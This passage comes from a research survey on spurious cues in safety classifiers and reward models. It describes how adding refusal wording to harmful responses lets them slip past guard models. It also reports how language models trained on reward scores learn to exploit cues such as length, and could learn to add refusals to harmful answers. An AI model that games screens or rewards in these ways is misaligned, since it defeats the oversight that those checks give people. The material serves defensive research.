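1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a test that a program can run, such as whether a text has more than 300 words.
2. A program runs the tests on the training data. It keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
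3. The method checks the classifier on texts that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one associated with it. It drops the pattern if the classifier does not predict the associated label more often than it does for texts without the pattern.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the remaining patterns while preserving their meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the label is still correct.
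5. The method counts a pattern as a cue in use if the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label. The same tests can then sort the training data into groups for DFR or another correction method.

The language model adds information about the task that the texts and labels lack. It can propose length as a spurious pattern for a harm classifier because it encodes some of what "harm" means. The method therefore depends on how well the language model captures what the label is meant to record.

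On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including negation words and overlap between the two sentences, which researchers already knew were cues. The edits showed that BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa six, although both had been trained on the same data. Neither model used the pattern in which the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", even though its odds ratio was 10, meaning the odds of the associated label were ten times as high with the pattern as without it.

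The researchers also tested the method on two datasets of film reviews labelled positive or negative, where the proposed patterns were words that express sentiment. The edits confirmed none of the five patterns tested in one dataset and none of the eight in the other. The researchers expected this result because such words are part of what the label records. An edit that preserves a review's sentiment has to leave other evidence of that sentiment in the text, so the classifier's verdict shouldn't change much.

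On CivilComments, six of the ten patterns mentioned groups of people, and together they covered all eight groups that the dataset records except "male" and "female". Using nine of the patterns to form groups, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with hand-labelled groups. A simpler search for individual words that predict the label found only insults, and the resulting worst-group accuracy was 64.8%.

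This advantage did not hold for every correction method. With a product of experts, the patterns from *UNMASK* gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the individual words. For all eight groups, the patterns made the classifier more accurate on non-toxic comments but less accurate on toxic ones. An output screen with these changes would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful outputs.

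In chosen and rejected responses from the RewardBench2 dataset, length and the phrase "In summary," predicted the label. In the dataset's safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. The study did not test a classifier on these data, so the result does not show that any classifier relies on this cue. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 patterns that the language model proposed passed the statistical tests. That section may have no surface cues, or the model may have missed them.

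The method can't find cues that no simple program can detect, such as topic or writing style. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 6 failed to preserve the correct label. An edit can also change more than the intended pattern, and the language model often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate how much the classifier relies on any one of them.

### Classifying by modelling the whole text

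Li and colleagues do not search for cues at all. They use *generative classifiers*, which learn how likely a text is under each label, and assume that this will make the classifier learn core features along with any cues. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

where x is the text and y is the label. To classify text, they train a language model in the usual way, to predict each token from the ones before it, but begin every training text with a special token for its label. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each label token and choose the label under which the text is most likely.

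For example, a response might have a log-likelihood of −410 with the "harmful" token and −414 with "harmless". The response is then about 55 (e⁴) times as likely under "harmful". If the two labels are equally common, the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of about 98%.

A generative classifier should avoid gradient starvation, because even after it has learned length, it still has to predict the words of the responses that length classifies correctly. Li and colleagues measured the gradients on CivilComments. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from examples that the cue classified correctly quickly fell towards zero. In the generative classifier, it stayed about as large as the gradient from examples that the cue misclassified, and rose slightly during training.

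On the bird photographs, a generative image classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 32.2% to 79.4% and average accuracy from 88.8% to 96.8%. On the text dataset CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 61.4%, and average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. When Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, its worst-group accuracy was 35.7%. Training that classifier to predict the text as well, without giving it the label first, did not help. The improvement therefore seems to come from modelling the text separately for each label.

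Modelling both core and spurious features doesn't guarantee that the classifier will rely on the core ones. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that a simple generative classifier gave more weight to features that varied little among examples with the same label. When the core feature varied little, the classifier gave almost no weight to the spurious cue after only 16 training examples. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one, both on average and on examples that contradicted the cue.

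This could be a problem for output screens, because harmful responses vary widely in subject and wording, while a cue such as a stock refusal phrase is nearly the same every time. A generative screen would also need a separate pass through the model for each label, and Li and colleagues think generative classifiers currently take too much computation to be practical, especially for images.

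## Cues found in classifiers that screen AI outputs

The best-documented spurious cue in output classifiers is refusal wording, the language a model uses to decline a request. It correlates closely with the "harmless" label in training data, mainly because of how developers collect the responses.

### How building a dataset plants cues

Developers often take harmless responses from models with safety training and harmful ones from models without it. The label then correlates with the model's style, as in the Qwen team's data collection. It also correlates with refusal, because models with safety training tend to refuse harmful requests.

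Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built the WildGuardMix training set with a more controlled procedure. They sent synthetic prompts to several language models, with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the researchers recategorised those that did not match the intended label. They kept matched refusals and compliant answers, so among the harmful prompts, the topic of the request is a weak predictor of the label. But a refusal of a harmful prompt is harmless and a compliant answer usually isn't, so the matching leaves refusal as the most consistent difference between responses labelled harmful and those labelled harmless.

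Feng and colleagues counted the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, a set for guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict:

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

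A rule that labeled every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right for 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. In WildGuardMix, it would also catch every harmful response, and reweighting can't help because there are no harmful refusals to give more weight. GR-Train has 114 harmful refusals among these responses, and giving all four groups equal weight would make each of those refusals count about 94 times as much as usual.

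The *Aegis2.0* dataset (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) has more varied harmless responses. The model first used to generate responses complied with many harmful prompts, which left too few refusals, so the team had a second model write 5,200 responses that avoid helping with a harmful request. Some refuse directly, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the possible consequences or steer the conversation to a safer topic.

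This variety makes refusal wording a less reliable cue in training. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmless responses to harmful prompts. If all of them contain standard refusal wording, a guard can classify them correctly by that wording alone. If 500 of them redirect the user without it, a guard that treats its absence as a sign of harm will misclassify those 500, and training will push it towards other features. But the additions do not train the guard to recognise that refusal wording can accompany harmful content, because the labelling rules of *Aegis2.0* mark refusals as safe.

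The additions may also have introduced a new cue. One model wrote all 5,200 of them and another wrote the rest of the responses, so any stylistic pattern peculiar to the first model now predicts the label "safe".

### Language models as judges of safety

Both teams relied partly on language models for their labels. If such a model treats refusal wording as a sign of safety, it will label some harmful responses harmless, and those errors will enter the training data. Human annotators checked 500 of GPT-4's labels for WildGuardMix and agreed with 95% of the refusal labels but only 82% of the labels for harmful responses.

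Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges of which of two responses was safer. In one test, they paired each response with a copy that differed only in a surface feature, such as apologetic wording or greater length. The correct answer was always a tie, but most judges preferred the apologetic copy, by a net margin of up to 98%.

The effects were smaller in a more realistic test, which compared responses from two different models and then added a feature to all the responses from one of them. Apologetic wording changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to 30. Making responses longer without changing their meaning had almost no effect.

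Agreement with human annotators did not reveal these weaknesses. Larger judges generally agreed with people more often than smaller ones but were not consistently more robust. For example, suppose half the responses in a test set are safe, and apologies appear in 80% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. A judge that labels responses with an apology safe and all others unsafe will agree with the human labels 90% of the time.

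Combining judges reduced these biases, but even the most robust panel was still sensitive to apologies and the order of the responses. Its three members were chosen partly for their opposing biases. Ghosh and colleagues also used a panel of three, but they chose members whose labels closely matched those of an existing guard, which can't expose a cue that the guard and the panel share. It is unknown how much such cues affected their labels, because their panel judged responses one at a time, while Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested comparisons.

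### Adding refusal wording to harmful responses

To find out whether guards use the cue, Feng and colleagues added refusal wording to harmful responses and left the prompt and the rest of the response unchanged, so the correct verdict was still "harmful". They tested nine guards from six families on 282 harmful responses from the WildGuardMix test set and 394 from the *Aegis2.0* test set.

They count a harmful response as a detection failure if a guard flagged the original but passed at least one of three edited versions, each with a different refusal wording. Their *detection failure rate* is the share of all harmful responses that meet this definition. As a control, they added three sentences that did not refuse anything. On the WildGuardMix responses, the control sentences caused failure rates between 0.7% and 5.7%.

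Refusal wording caused an average failure rate of 16.4% in the seven guards that the researchers later repaired. These guards initially flagged only 72% of the harmful responses, so the wording undid nearly a quarter of their correct detections. A single wording would cause fewer failures, because the measure counts a failure if any of the three wordings succeeds.

The problem also appeared in guards whose developers have not disclosed their training data, and it was generally worse in smaller versions of the same guard. Seven of the guards failed to some extent with each of six wordings, so deleting one stock phrase from the input would not fix the problem.

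Two guards trained on *Aegis2.0* or data derived from it were much less affected. On the WildGuardMix responses, their failure rates were at most 1.4 percentage points higher with refusal wording than with the control sentences. This fits the explanation that varied harmless responses weaken the cue. But the guards also differ in their underlying models and training procedures, so a stronger test would train the same model on each dataset.

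### Why refusal is hard to remove

Refusal wording, unlike length, is sometimes evidence of whether a response is harmful. When a response contains only a refusal, the wording is good evidence that it is harmless, because the model has withheld what the user asked for. The wording is irrelevant when harmful instructions accompany it. A classifier that identified harmful content perfectly could ignore refusals, but real classifiers are often uncertain, and refusal wording can help them recognize when a passage about a dangerous subject is part of an explanation of why the model won't help.

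Most of the removal methods described earlier hide a cue in every response. If a screen's verdicts were independent of whether a response is a refusal, it would flag the same share of refusals and compliant answers. None of the refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix are labelled harmful, compared with 78% of the compliant answers. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, such a screen could be at most 61% accurate on these responses, which is no better than flagging nothing. Requiring independence only within each label would avoid this limit, but that requires harmful responses that contain refusals, which the dataset lacks.

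Many guards must also label whether a response is a refusal, so their developers can't erase that information from the representation. Rao and colleagues explain why this label has to be separate from the harm label. A model should answer a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Refusing would be needless but as harmless as answering, so developers can't use a harm label to detect that a model refuses too much.

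Guards' errors suggest that judging harm and detecting refusals are at least partly separate inside the model. Five of the guards that Feng and colleagues tested label refusals as well as harm. When added wording changed the harm verdict, it also changed the label from "compliance" to "refusal" in 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. In the other cases, the guard still labelled the response as compliance but no longer flagged it as harmful.

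### Suppressing a few internal components

This partial separation makes a narrower repair possible. Feng and colleagues searched each guard for the components that turn refusal wording into a wrong verdict, then switched them off. These components were *attention heads*, which carry information between tokens, and *neurons*, which process the representation of each token. Each adds its own contribution to the representation, so a program can remove one without changing the others' weights.

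The method gives every component a gate with a value of 1 or 0. It then runs two versions of the guard. The retained version keeps the components whose gate is 1, and the complementary version keeps those whose gate is 0. Training leaves the guard's original weights frozen and adjusts only the gates, to minimise

L = λ_corr L_corr(M) + λ_sc L_sc(1 − M) + γ L_sparse

Here M is the full set of gates and 1 − M is the same set with every value swapped. For most of the guards, the three terms are:

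- **L_corr** is the loss of the retained version on unedited responses, half of them refusals and half compliant answers. The targets are the original guard's own outputs, so this term preserves normal behaviour.
- **L_sc** is the loss of the complementary version on harmful responses to which the researchers had added refusal wording. The target is the original guard's mistaken verdict, "harmless", so this term collects the components that produce the mistake.
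- **L_sparse** grows with the share of components in the complementary version, so it keeps that share small.

The weights were λ_corr = 10, λ_sc = 1 and γ = 10. If a neuron contributes only to the mistaken verdict, moving it to the complementary version lowers L_sc and has little effect on L_corr. If the guard also uses the neuron to classify ordinary responses, moving it raises L_corr, which has ten times the weight of L_sc. The sparsity term keeps neurons that affect neither loss in the retained version.

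A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient for training. The method therefore stores a number t for each gate and computes σ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. Like gradient reversal, it uses different rules for the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the gate is 1 if σ(t) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the backward pass, training uses the gradient of σ(t).

When training ends, the developer sets the weights of the rejected components to zero and discards the gates, so the repaired guard runs at the same speed as before. Finding the gates took up to 450 examples per guard and a few hours on one graphics processor. The method suppressed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

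Kumar and colleagues found that erasure can damage core features, and the choice of examples reduces this risk. Every example was a harmful response that the guard stopped flagging when refusal wording was added. The harmful content did not change, so the wording must have caused the change in verdict. WildGuardMix lacks responses of this kind, and a developer could also add them to the training data as counterfactual pairs.

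The table gives averages over the seven repaired guards. BeaverTails is a separate dataset that the researchers did not use to find the components.

| Test set | Failure rate, before and after | Recall, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 16.4% → 3.4% | 71.6% → 76.7% | 75.3% → 75.0% |
| *Aegis2.0* | 20.4% → 4.1% | 75.6% → 82.3% | 76.7% → 79.2% |
| BeaverTails | 17.0% → 4.0% | 73.1% → 77.4% | 79.9% → 82.3% |

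The failure rate fell by about 80% on the first two test sets and 76% on BeaverTails. The repair had little effect on how well the guards recognised genuine refusals. Across the five guards that label refusals, the average share recognised fell from 98.9% to 96.9%, and F1 for refusal changed by at most 2.1 points.

After the repair, average recall on WildGuardMix rose by five points while F1 stayed about the same, so precision must have fallen. The published scores imply a drop from about 80% to 74%, which means more false alarms. Some of the improvement might therefore come from guards simply becoming more likely to flag any response. Lowering the flagging threshold would have a similar effect, and the study does not compare the repair with that simpler change.

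After the repair, the seven guards had an average failure rate of 3.4% on WildGuardMix, slightly below the 4.2% that the control sentences caused before it. Some of the remaining failures may therefore reflect general instability rather than refusal wording. However, the guards differed widely, and one still failed on more than a tenth of the harmful responses.

Suppressing only neurons in one guard reduced its failure rate to zero but also reduced recall from 67% to 30% and F1 from 76% to 42%. A guard that misses most harmful responses from the start has few correct verdicts to lose, so a low failure rate means little unless recall is also known. Suppressing only attention heads preserved F1 but left a failure rate of 16%.

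The researchers used the same three refusal wordings to find the components and to test the repair. The BeaverTails results show that the repair works on new responses, but not how well it works when refusals are worded differently.

### Keywords in classifiers of prompts

A person can recognise and describe some cues, such as refusal wording. Other cues consist of many small differences in vocabulary. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, using classifiers that screen users' prompts. They did not test classifiers that screen responses, but developers often train a single classifier to screen both prompts and responses.

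In WildGuardMix's training data, harmless prompts are often questions and harmful ones tend to be instructions. Language models wrote many of these prompts, and synthetic text tends to follow regular patterns. The researchers ranked words by local mutual information, which T.Y.S.S and colleagues used on court judgments, and found that common words with no connection to harm were strongly associated with a label.

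They then tested two guards on meaningless strings made of words associated with the "harmful" label. Both guards generally flagged more strings as the number of such words grew, and flagged more of these strings than strings of random words. Adding words associated with "harmless" to harmful prompts made the guards flag fewer of them. Feng and colleagues point out that a long list of added words can change what a prompt means, so the evidence is weaker than in the refusal experiment.

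To reduce one guard's reliance on keywords, Tasawong and colleagues adjusted its scores without retraining it:

f′(X) = f(X) − α × λ × f(do(X))

Here f(X) is the guard's score for prompt X, and do(X) is the same prompt with its words in random order. Shuffling destroys most of the meaning but keeps every keyword, so f(do(X)) estimates how much of the score comes from keywords alone. The weight λ depends on the share of the prompt's words that are associated with a label, and α sets the strength of the correction. For example, if the original score is 2.0, the shuffled prompt scores 1.5, λ is 0.4 and α is 1, the corrected score is 2.0 − (1 × 0.4 × 1.5) = 1.4.

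The table gives averages over six test sets, with α = 1 for both corrections.

| Correction | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Less reliance on words associated with "harmful" | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Less reliance on words associated with "harmless" | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Each correction reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The best F1 at any strength was 80.8%, only 1.2 points above the original. A developer could make a similar trade by moving the flagging threshold. The gain is limited partly because the shuffled prompt still contains words that are legitimate evidence, such as the name of a weapon, so the correction removes some of the core feature too. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that reducing a cue's influence is not enough, and that training must also promote the features the guard is supposed to use.

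### Holding out whole datasets

Developers often train a classifier on many datasets combined, each with its own topics, formatting and style. If a dataset contains mostly harmful examples, anything that identifies it becomes a cue for harm. Developers may not be able to list these cues, but they can train on all the datasets except one and test on the one left out to estimate how much the cues might inflate a test score.

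Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including requests for harmful content and *prompt injections* (instructions an attacker plants in text that an AI system will read). The classifiers were linear probes of a language model's internal activations. The data was about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, eleven of which each contained only malicious or only benign prompts. Going by the published counts, a rule that identified a prompt's dataset and returned that dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time.

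Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When he held out each dataset in turn, it fell to 0.912, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

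The activations contained the information needed for a rule based on the source dataset. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations, and 96.6% of the time using a version that a second network had rewritten as a long list of mostly inactive features, which are easier to interpret.

Fomin then tried to remove the dataset's identity from the raw activations by projecting out the 16 directions that best predicted it. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 0.02 points after he removed 16 random directions. Accuracy on some individual datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on a dataset of emails with planted instructions and falling by 34.4 points on one with instructions planted in the output of software tools.

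Those two datasets contain the same general kind of attack, so the projection did not simply help with one kind and hurt with another. Both contain only malicious prompts, so the figures are detection rates and don't show whether the projection changed the number of false alarms on ordinary emails or tool outputs.

The results were probably uneven because some directions carry information about both the dataset and the attack, so the projection removed some of each. About 9.2% of the malicious-prompt classifier's weight vector lay in the 16 directions that identified the dataset, compared with about 0.4% expected for 16 random directions.

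Other standard methods did no better. Fomin tried seven methods in total, including adversarial training against a dataset discriminator and several kinds of reweighting. These methods changed average accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Adversarial training gained 0.4 points on average, but its effects on individual datasets varied widely. Fomin did not search every setting, so some methods might do better with other settings.

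### Whether the cues cause the drop

A classifier can also fail on a held-out dataset because its training data contained no attacks of that kind. When Fomin held out two datasets of direct harmful requests together, accuracy on them was 44.6%, compared with 71.1% when he held out one at a time. Holding out both probably removed useful examples of harmful requests, which can cause errors even if the classifier uses no spurious cue.

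To look for cues more directly, Fomin measured how much the weight of each interpretable feature depended on any one dataset:

r = min over i of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ w

Here w is the feature's weight when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 without one dataset, r is 0.1, and most of the feature's weight came from that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had an r below 0.5. That cutoff is a judgment call, and the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

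Removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features supplied much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that such features cause the drop on held-out datasets.

In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents. They distinguished between whether a cue predicts the label, whether it correlates with the guard's verdict, and whether changing only the cue changes the verdict. To test whether a cue predicts the label, they used a rule that looked only at which software tool an action used and assigned that tool's most common label in the training data. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training and test data covered the same areas of work, but 0.495 when the test data came from a held-out area, where most of the tools were new.

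For the third question, the researchers edited tool names and the marker around untrusted text, and tried to leave the safety of each action unchanged. Some guards give different answers to identical inputs, so they repeated each test and compared the effects of the edits with those of a harmless formatting change. The edits changed how often one guard blocked actions labelled safe, but had almost no effect on another guard that received the same inputs.

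## When the screened AI changes or is trained on the classifier's score

A thoroughly tested output screen can still fail after the developer replaces the language model it screens. If the old model answered harmful requests at length and the new one answers them briefly, a screen that relies on length to detect harm will miss the new model's harmful responses. A cue like length can also cause problems if the developer trains the language model to get good scores from the screen, because the model then learns to produce the cue.

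### Responses from an unfamiliar model

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how much style alone matters. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten responses matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. The researchers then ran four safety classifiers on each version. The story style had the largest effect:

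| Classifier | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the classifiers missed more harm and raised fewer false alarms, as would happen if the story style lowered every response's harm score. A lower flagging threshold might recover some of those misses, but it would add to LLaMA Guard's false alarms, which had already increased. The sample is small, and WildGuard missed only five more harmful responses after restyling. Restyling also only imitates a change of model, because a new model would differ in content as well as style.

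In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human annotators labelled 6,642 answers that four models gave to harmful requests. The researchers had altered many of the requests to get past the models' safety training. The four classifiers in the study all date from 2024, and three of the four models that gave the answers date from 2025, so the classifiers can't have learned from those three models' responses. On average, the classifiers were only slightly more accurate than chance.

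That figure overstates the problem for ordinary use. To save labelling effort, the researchers gave the annotators only responses that a fifth classifier had marked as harmful. The fifth classifier had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the test. The attacks also distorted some responses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a new model.

A classifier can also do much worse on new data for reasons that validation doesn't reveal. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to classify traces of AI output as safe or unsafe. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.834 on validation data from the same source as its training data, but 0.448 on the competition's test data. The team switched to a rule that called a trace safe if the user's request was harmless or the response contained a refusal, which it detected with over 100 patterns in 22 languages.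 This rule reached an F1 of 0.66. It did better by relying explicitly on refusal wording, so it would pass any harmful response that contained one of the listed refusals.

Some classifiers read a language model's embeddings (its internal representations of a text) instead of the text. Updating the model changes the input to these classifiers even if the text stays the same. In simulations for *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), such classifiers failed once the embeddings had drifted by about 1% to 2%. The paper recommends retraining the classifier with every model update and keeping a labelled test set current. Drift can move core features too, so a classifier can fail this way even if it doesn't rely on a spurious cue.

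### Watching the scores for a change

Labelling new responses after every update is expensive, so *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes monitoring the classifier's scores. The monitor compares recent scores with earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of the earlier scores were below 0.2 but only 35% of the recent ones are, the gap at 0.2 is 25 percentage points. A large enough gap triggers an alarm. The method then adjusts the rule for when the classifier abstains, but this adjustment has no guarantee and often failed in the paper's tests.

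The monitor can also miss a change completely. Suppose half of the old model's responses are short and harmless and half are long and harmful. A new model writes short harmful responses and long harmless ones, in equal numbers. A screen that measures length gives the same distribution of scores for both models, so the monitor detects no change, even though every verdict on the new model's responses is wrong. Only labelled responses from the new model would reveal these errors.

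### How reward models came to favour length

The best-documented case of training on a classifier's score comes from *reward models*, which score a language model's responses during training. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The model assigns each response a score r, and the probability that the first response is better is

P(1 is better than 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

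where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to write responses with high scores. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting point. Training a language model to avoid an output screen's flags would create the same incentive, and if the screen trusted refusal wording, the model could learn to add refusals to harmful answers.

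In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated why RLHF made responses longer. They used two question-answering datasets, WebGPT and Stack, and a conversation dataset, RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped responses into 20-token length bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain within length bins | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
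|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from writing longer responses. The last two columns show how often language models simulating annotators preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's. A reward that measured only how close a response came to a target length did about as well as the learned reward.

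Annotators that favour longer responses could explain part of this result. But when the researchers sampled eight responses from the original model and kept the longest, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those responses were longer than those from length-only training. Training on length must therefore have changed other qualities of the responses.

The researchers traced the problem mainly to the reward models, and balancing the training pairs by length did not reliably fix it. On WebGPT, balancing changed the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

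### How selection magnifies a small bonus

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still favour bad responses once a developer selects for high scores. Suppose it gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.15 points for every 100 words, and a language model produces three kinds of response:

| Response | Share | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 60% | 200 | 1.30 |
| Wrong and concise | 35% | 200 | 0.30 |
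| Wrong and rambling | 5% | 1,000 | 1.50 |

If a test pairs random correct answers with random wrong ones, the reward model scores the correct answer higher 87.5% of the time, because seven in eight wrong answers are concise. In *best-of-N* sampling, the developer samples N responses to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen response is correct only if the sample contains at least one correct response and no rambling ones, which has a probability of 0.95ᴺ − 0.35ᴺ.

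| Responses sampled | Chosen response is correct | Average length of chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 240 words |
| 4 | 80% | 348 words |
| 16 | 44% | 648 words |
| 64 | 4% | 970 words |

Selection helps at first because it removes the wrong concise answers. With larger samples, a rambling answer is almost certain to appear, and its 1.5-point length bonus makes it score higher than a correct concise answer. If the model also wrote long correct answers, selection would favour those, and the main problem would be unnecessary length.

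Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If training penalizes moving away from the starting model with strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score ÷ β). In this example, 83% of responses would be correct at β = 0.5, but only 18% at β = 0.05.

Safety tests can also select for a classifier's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a best-of-N attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request and looks for one that a classifier flags as harmful. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, a set of 1,000 harmless responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one false alarm. The paper found that this attack's reported success came disproportionately from such errors.

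### Giving length its own output

The simplest fix is to subtract a length penalty from the reward, but the right penalty can change during training. *ODIN* (2024) instead builds a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning begins.

The quality and length outputs are linear layers on the same encoder. During training, their sum has to predict which response people preferred. Suppose the preferred response gets 0.5 for quality and 0.8 for length, and the other gets 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 1.3 and 0.5, so the reward model gives the preferred response a 69% chance of being better. Without the length output, this falls to 55%.

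Nothing so far stops the quality output from measuring length too. ODIN therefore adds a second loss:

L_length = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here r_Q is the quality score, r_L is the length score and ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third loss, the absolute value of the dot product of the two layers' weights, pushes those weights towards being perpendicular. Setting all the quality layer's weights to zero would satisfy these two losses, so the researchers fix the size of each layer's weights.

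The reward model ODIN was trained on 22,065 examples of human preferences. Its quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with response length, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. At similar response lengths, language models trained with ODIN generally got better ratings from GPT-4 than those trained with the ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty was added to the ordinary model's reward. In a study of eight students, the students also preferred the responses from ODIN-trained models.

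However, a near-zero correlation did not remove the preference for length within pairs:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer response | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that ODIN chose the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation between score and length can still be near zero because it is measured across many prompts. If prompts that call for long answers tend to get lower scores, the correlation can hide a preference for the longer of two responses to the same prompt. This is the preference that matters for best-of-N, which compares responses to the same prompt.

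ODIN works only for a cue that the developer has named and can measure. The same is true of the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which covers five style cues, including length in characters and number of paragraphs (measured by counting breaks in the text).

### Training pairs for cues that nobody has named

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, claim to reduce reliance on cues without naming them. Their method, Crome, names the core features instead and adds two kinds of counterfactual pair to the training data:

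1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine a response's quality, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites responses to make one of these attributes better or worse. The better version gets the label "preferred". For example, the model might insert a factual error into a good explanation of photosynthesis.
3. The method takes pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Two explanations of photosynthesis are equally useless as answers to a question about tax, so this pair gets the label "tie".
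4. It keeps mainly the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, then trains on these and the original data.

If Δ is the difference between two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is 0.693 when the scores are equal and 1.127 when they differ by 2, so training pushes tied responses towards the same score. (The paper's combined formula has a minus sign in front of this loss, which would push them apart, but the description makes the intention clear.)

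The researchers used RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, to compare Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. They started from three language models and trained two versions of each, one that compares two responses directly and one that scores each response separately. The table gives accuracy on the safety questions and on Chat-Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons.

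| Base model and version | Safety, RRM → Crome | Chat-Hard, RRM → Crome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, direct | 74.7% → 87.1% | 71.1% → 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, separate | 73.1% → 84.1% | 69.2% → 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 75.3% → 82.2% | 64.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate | 72.4% → 78.9% | 59.7% → 58.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, direct | 47.6% → 55.1% | 43.8% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, separate | 50.1% → 60.0% | 49.3% → 53.6% |

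The safety gains are large and consistent, but Crome did worse than RRM on Chat-Hard in half of the comparisons.

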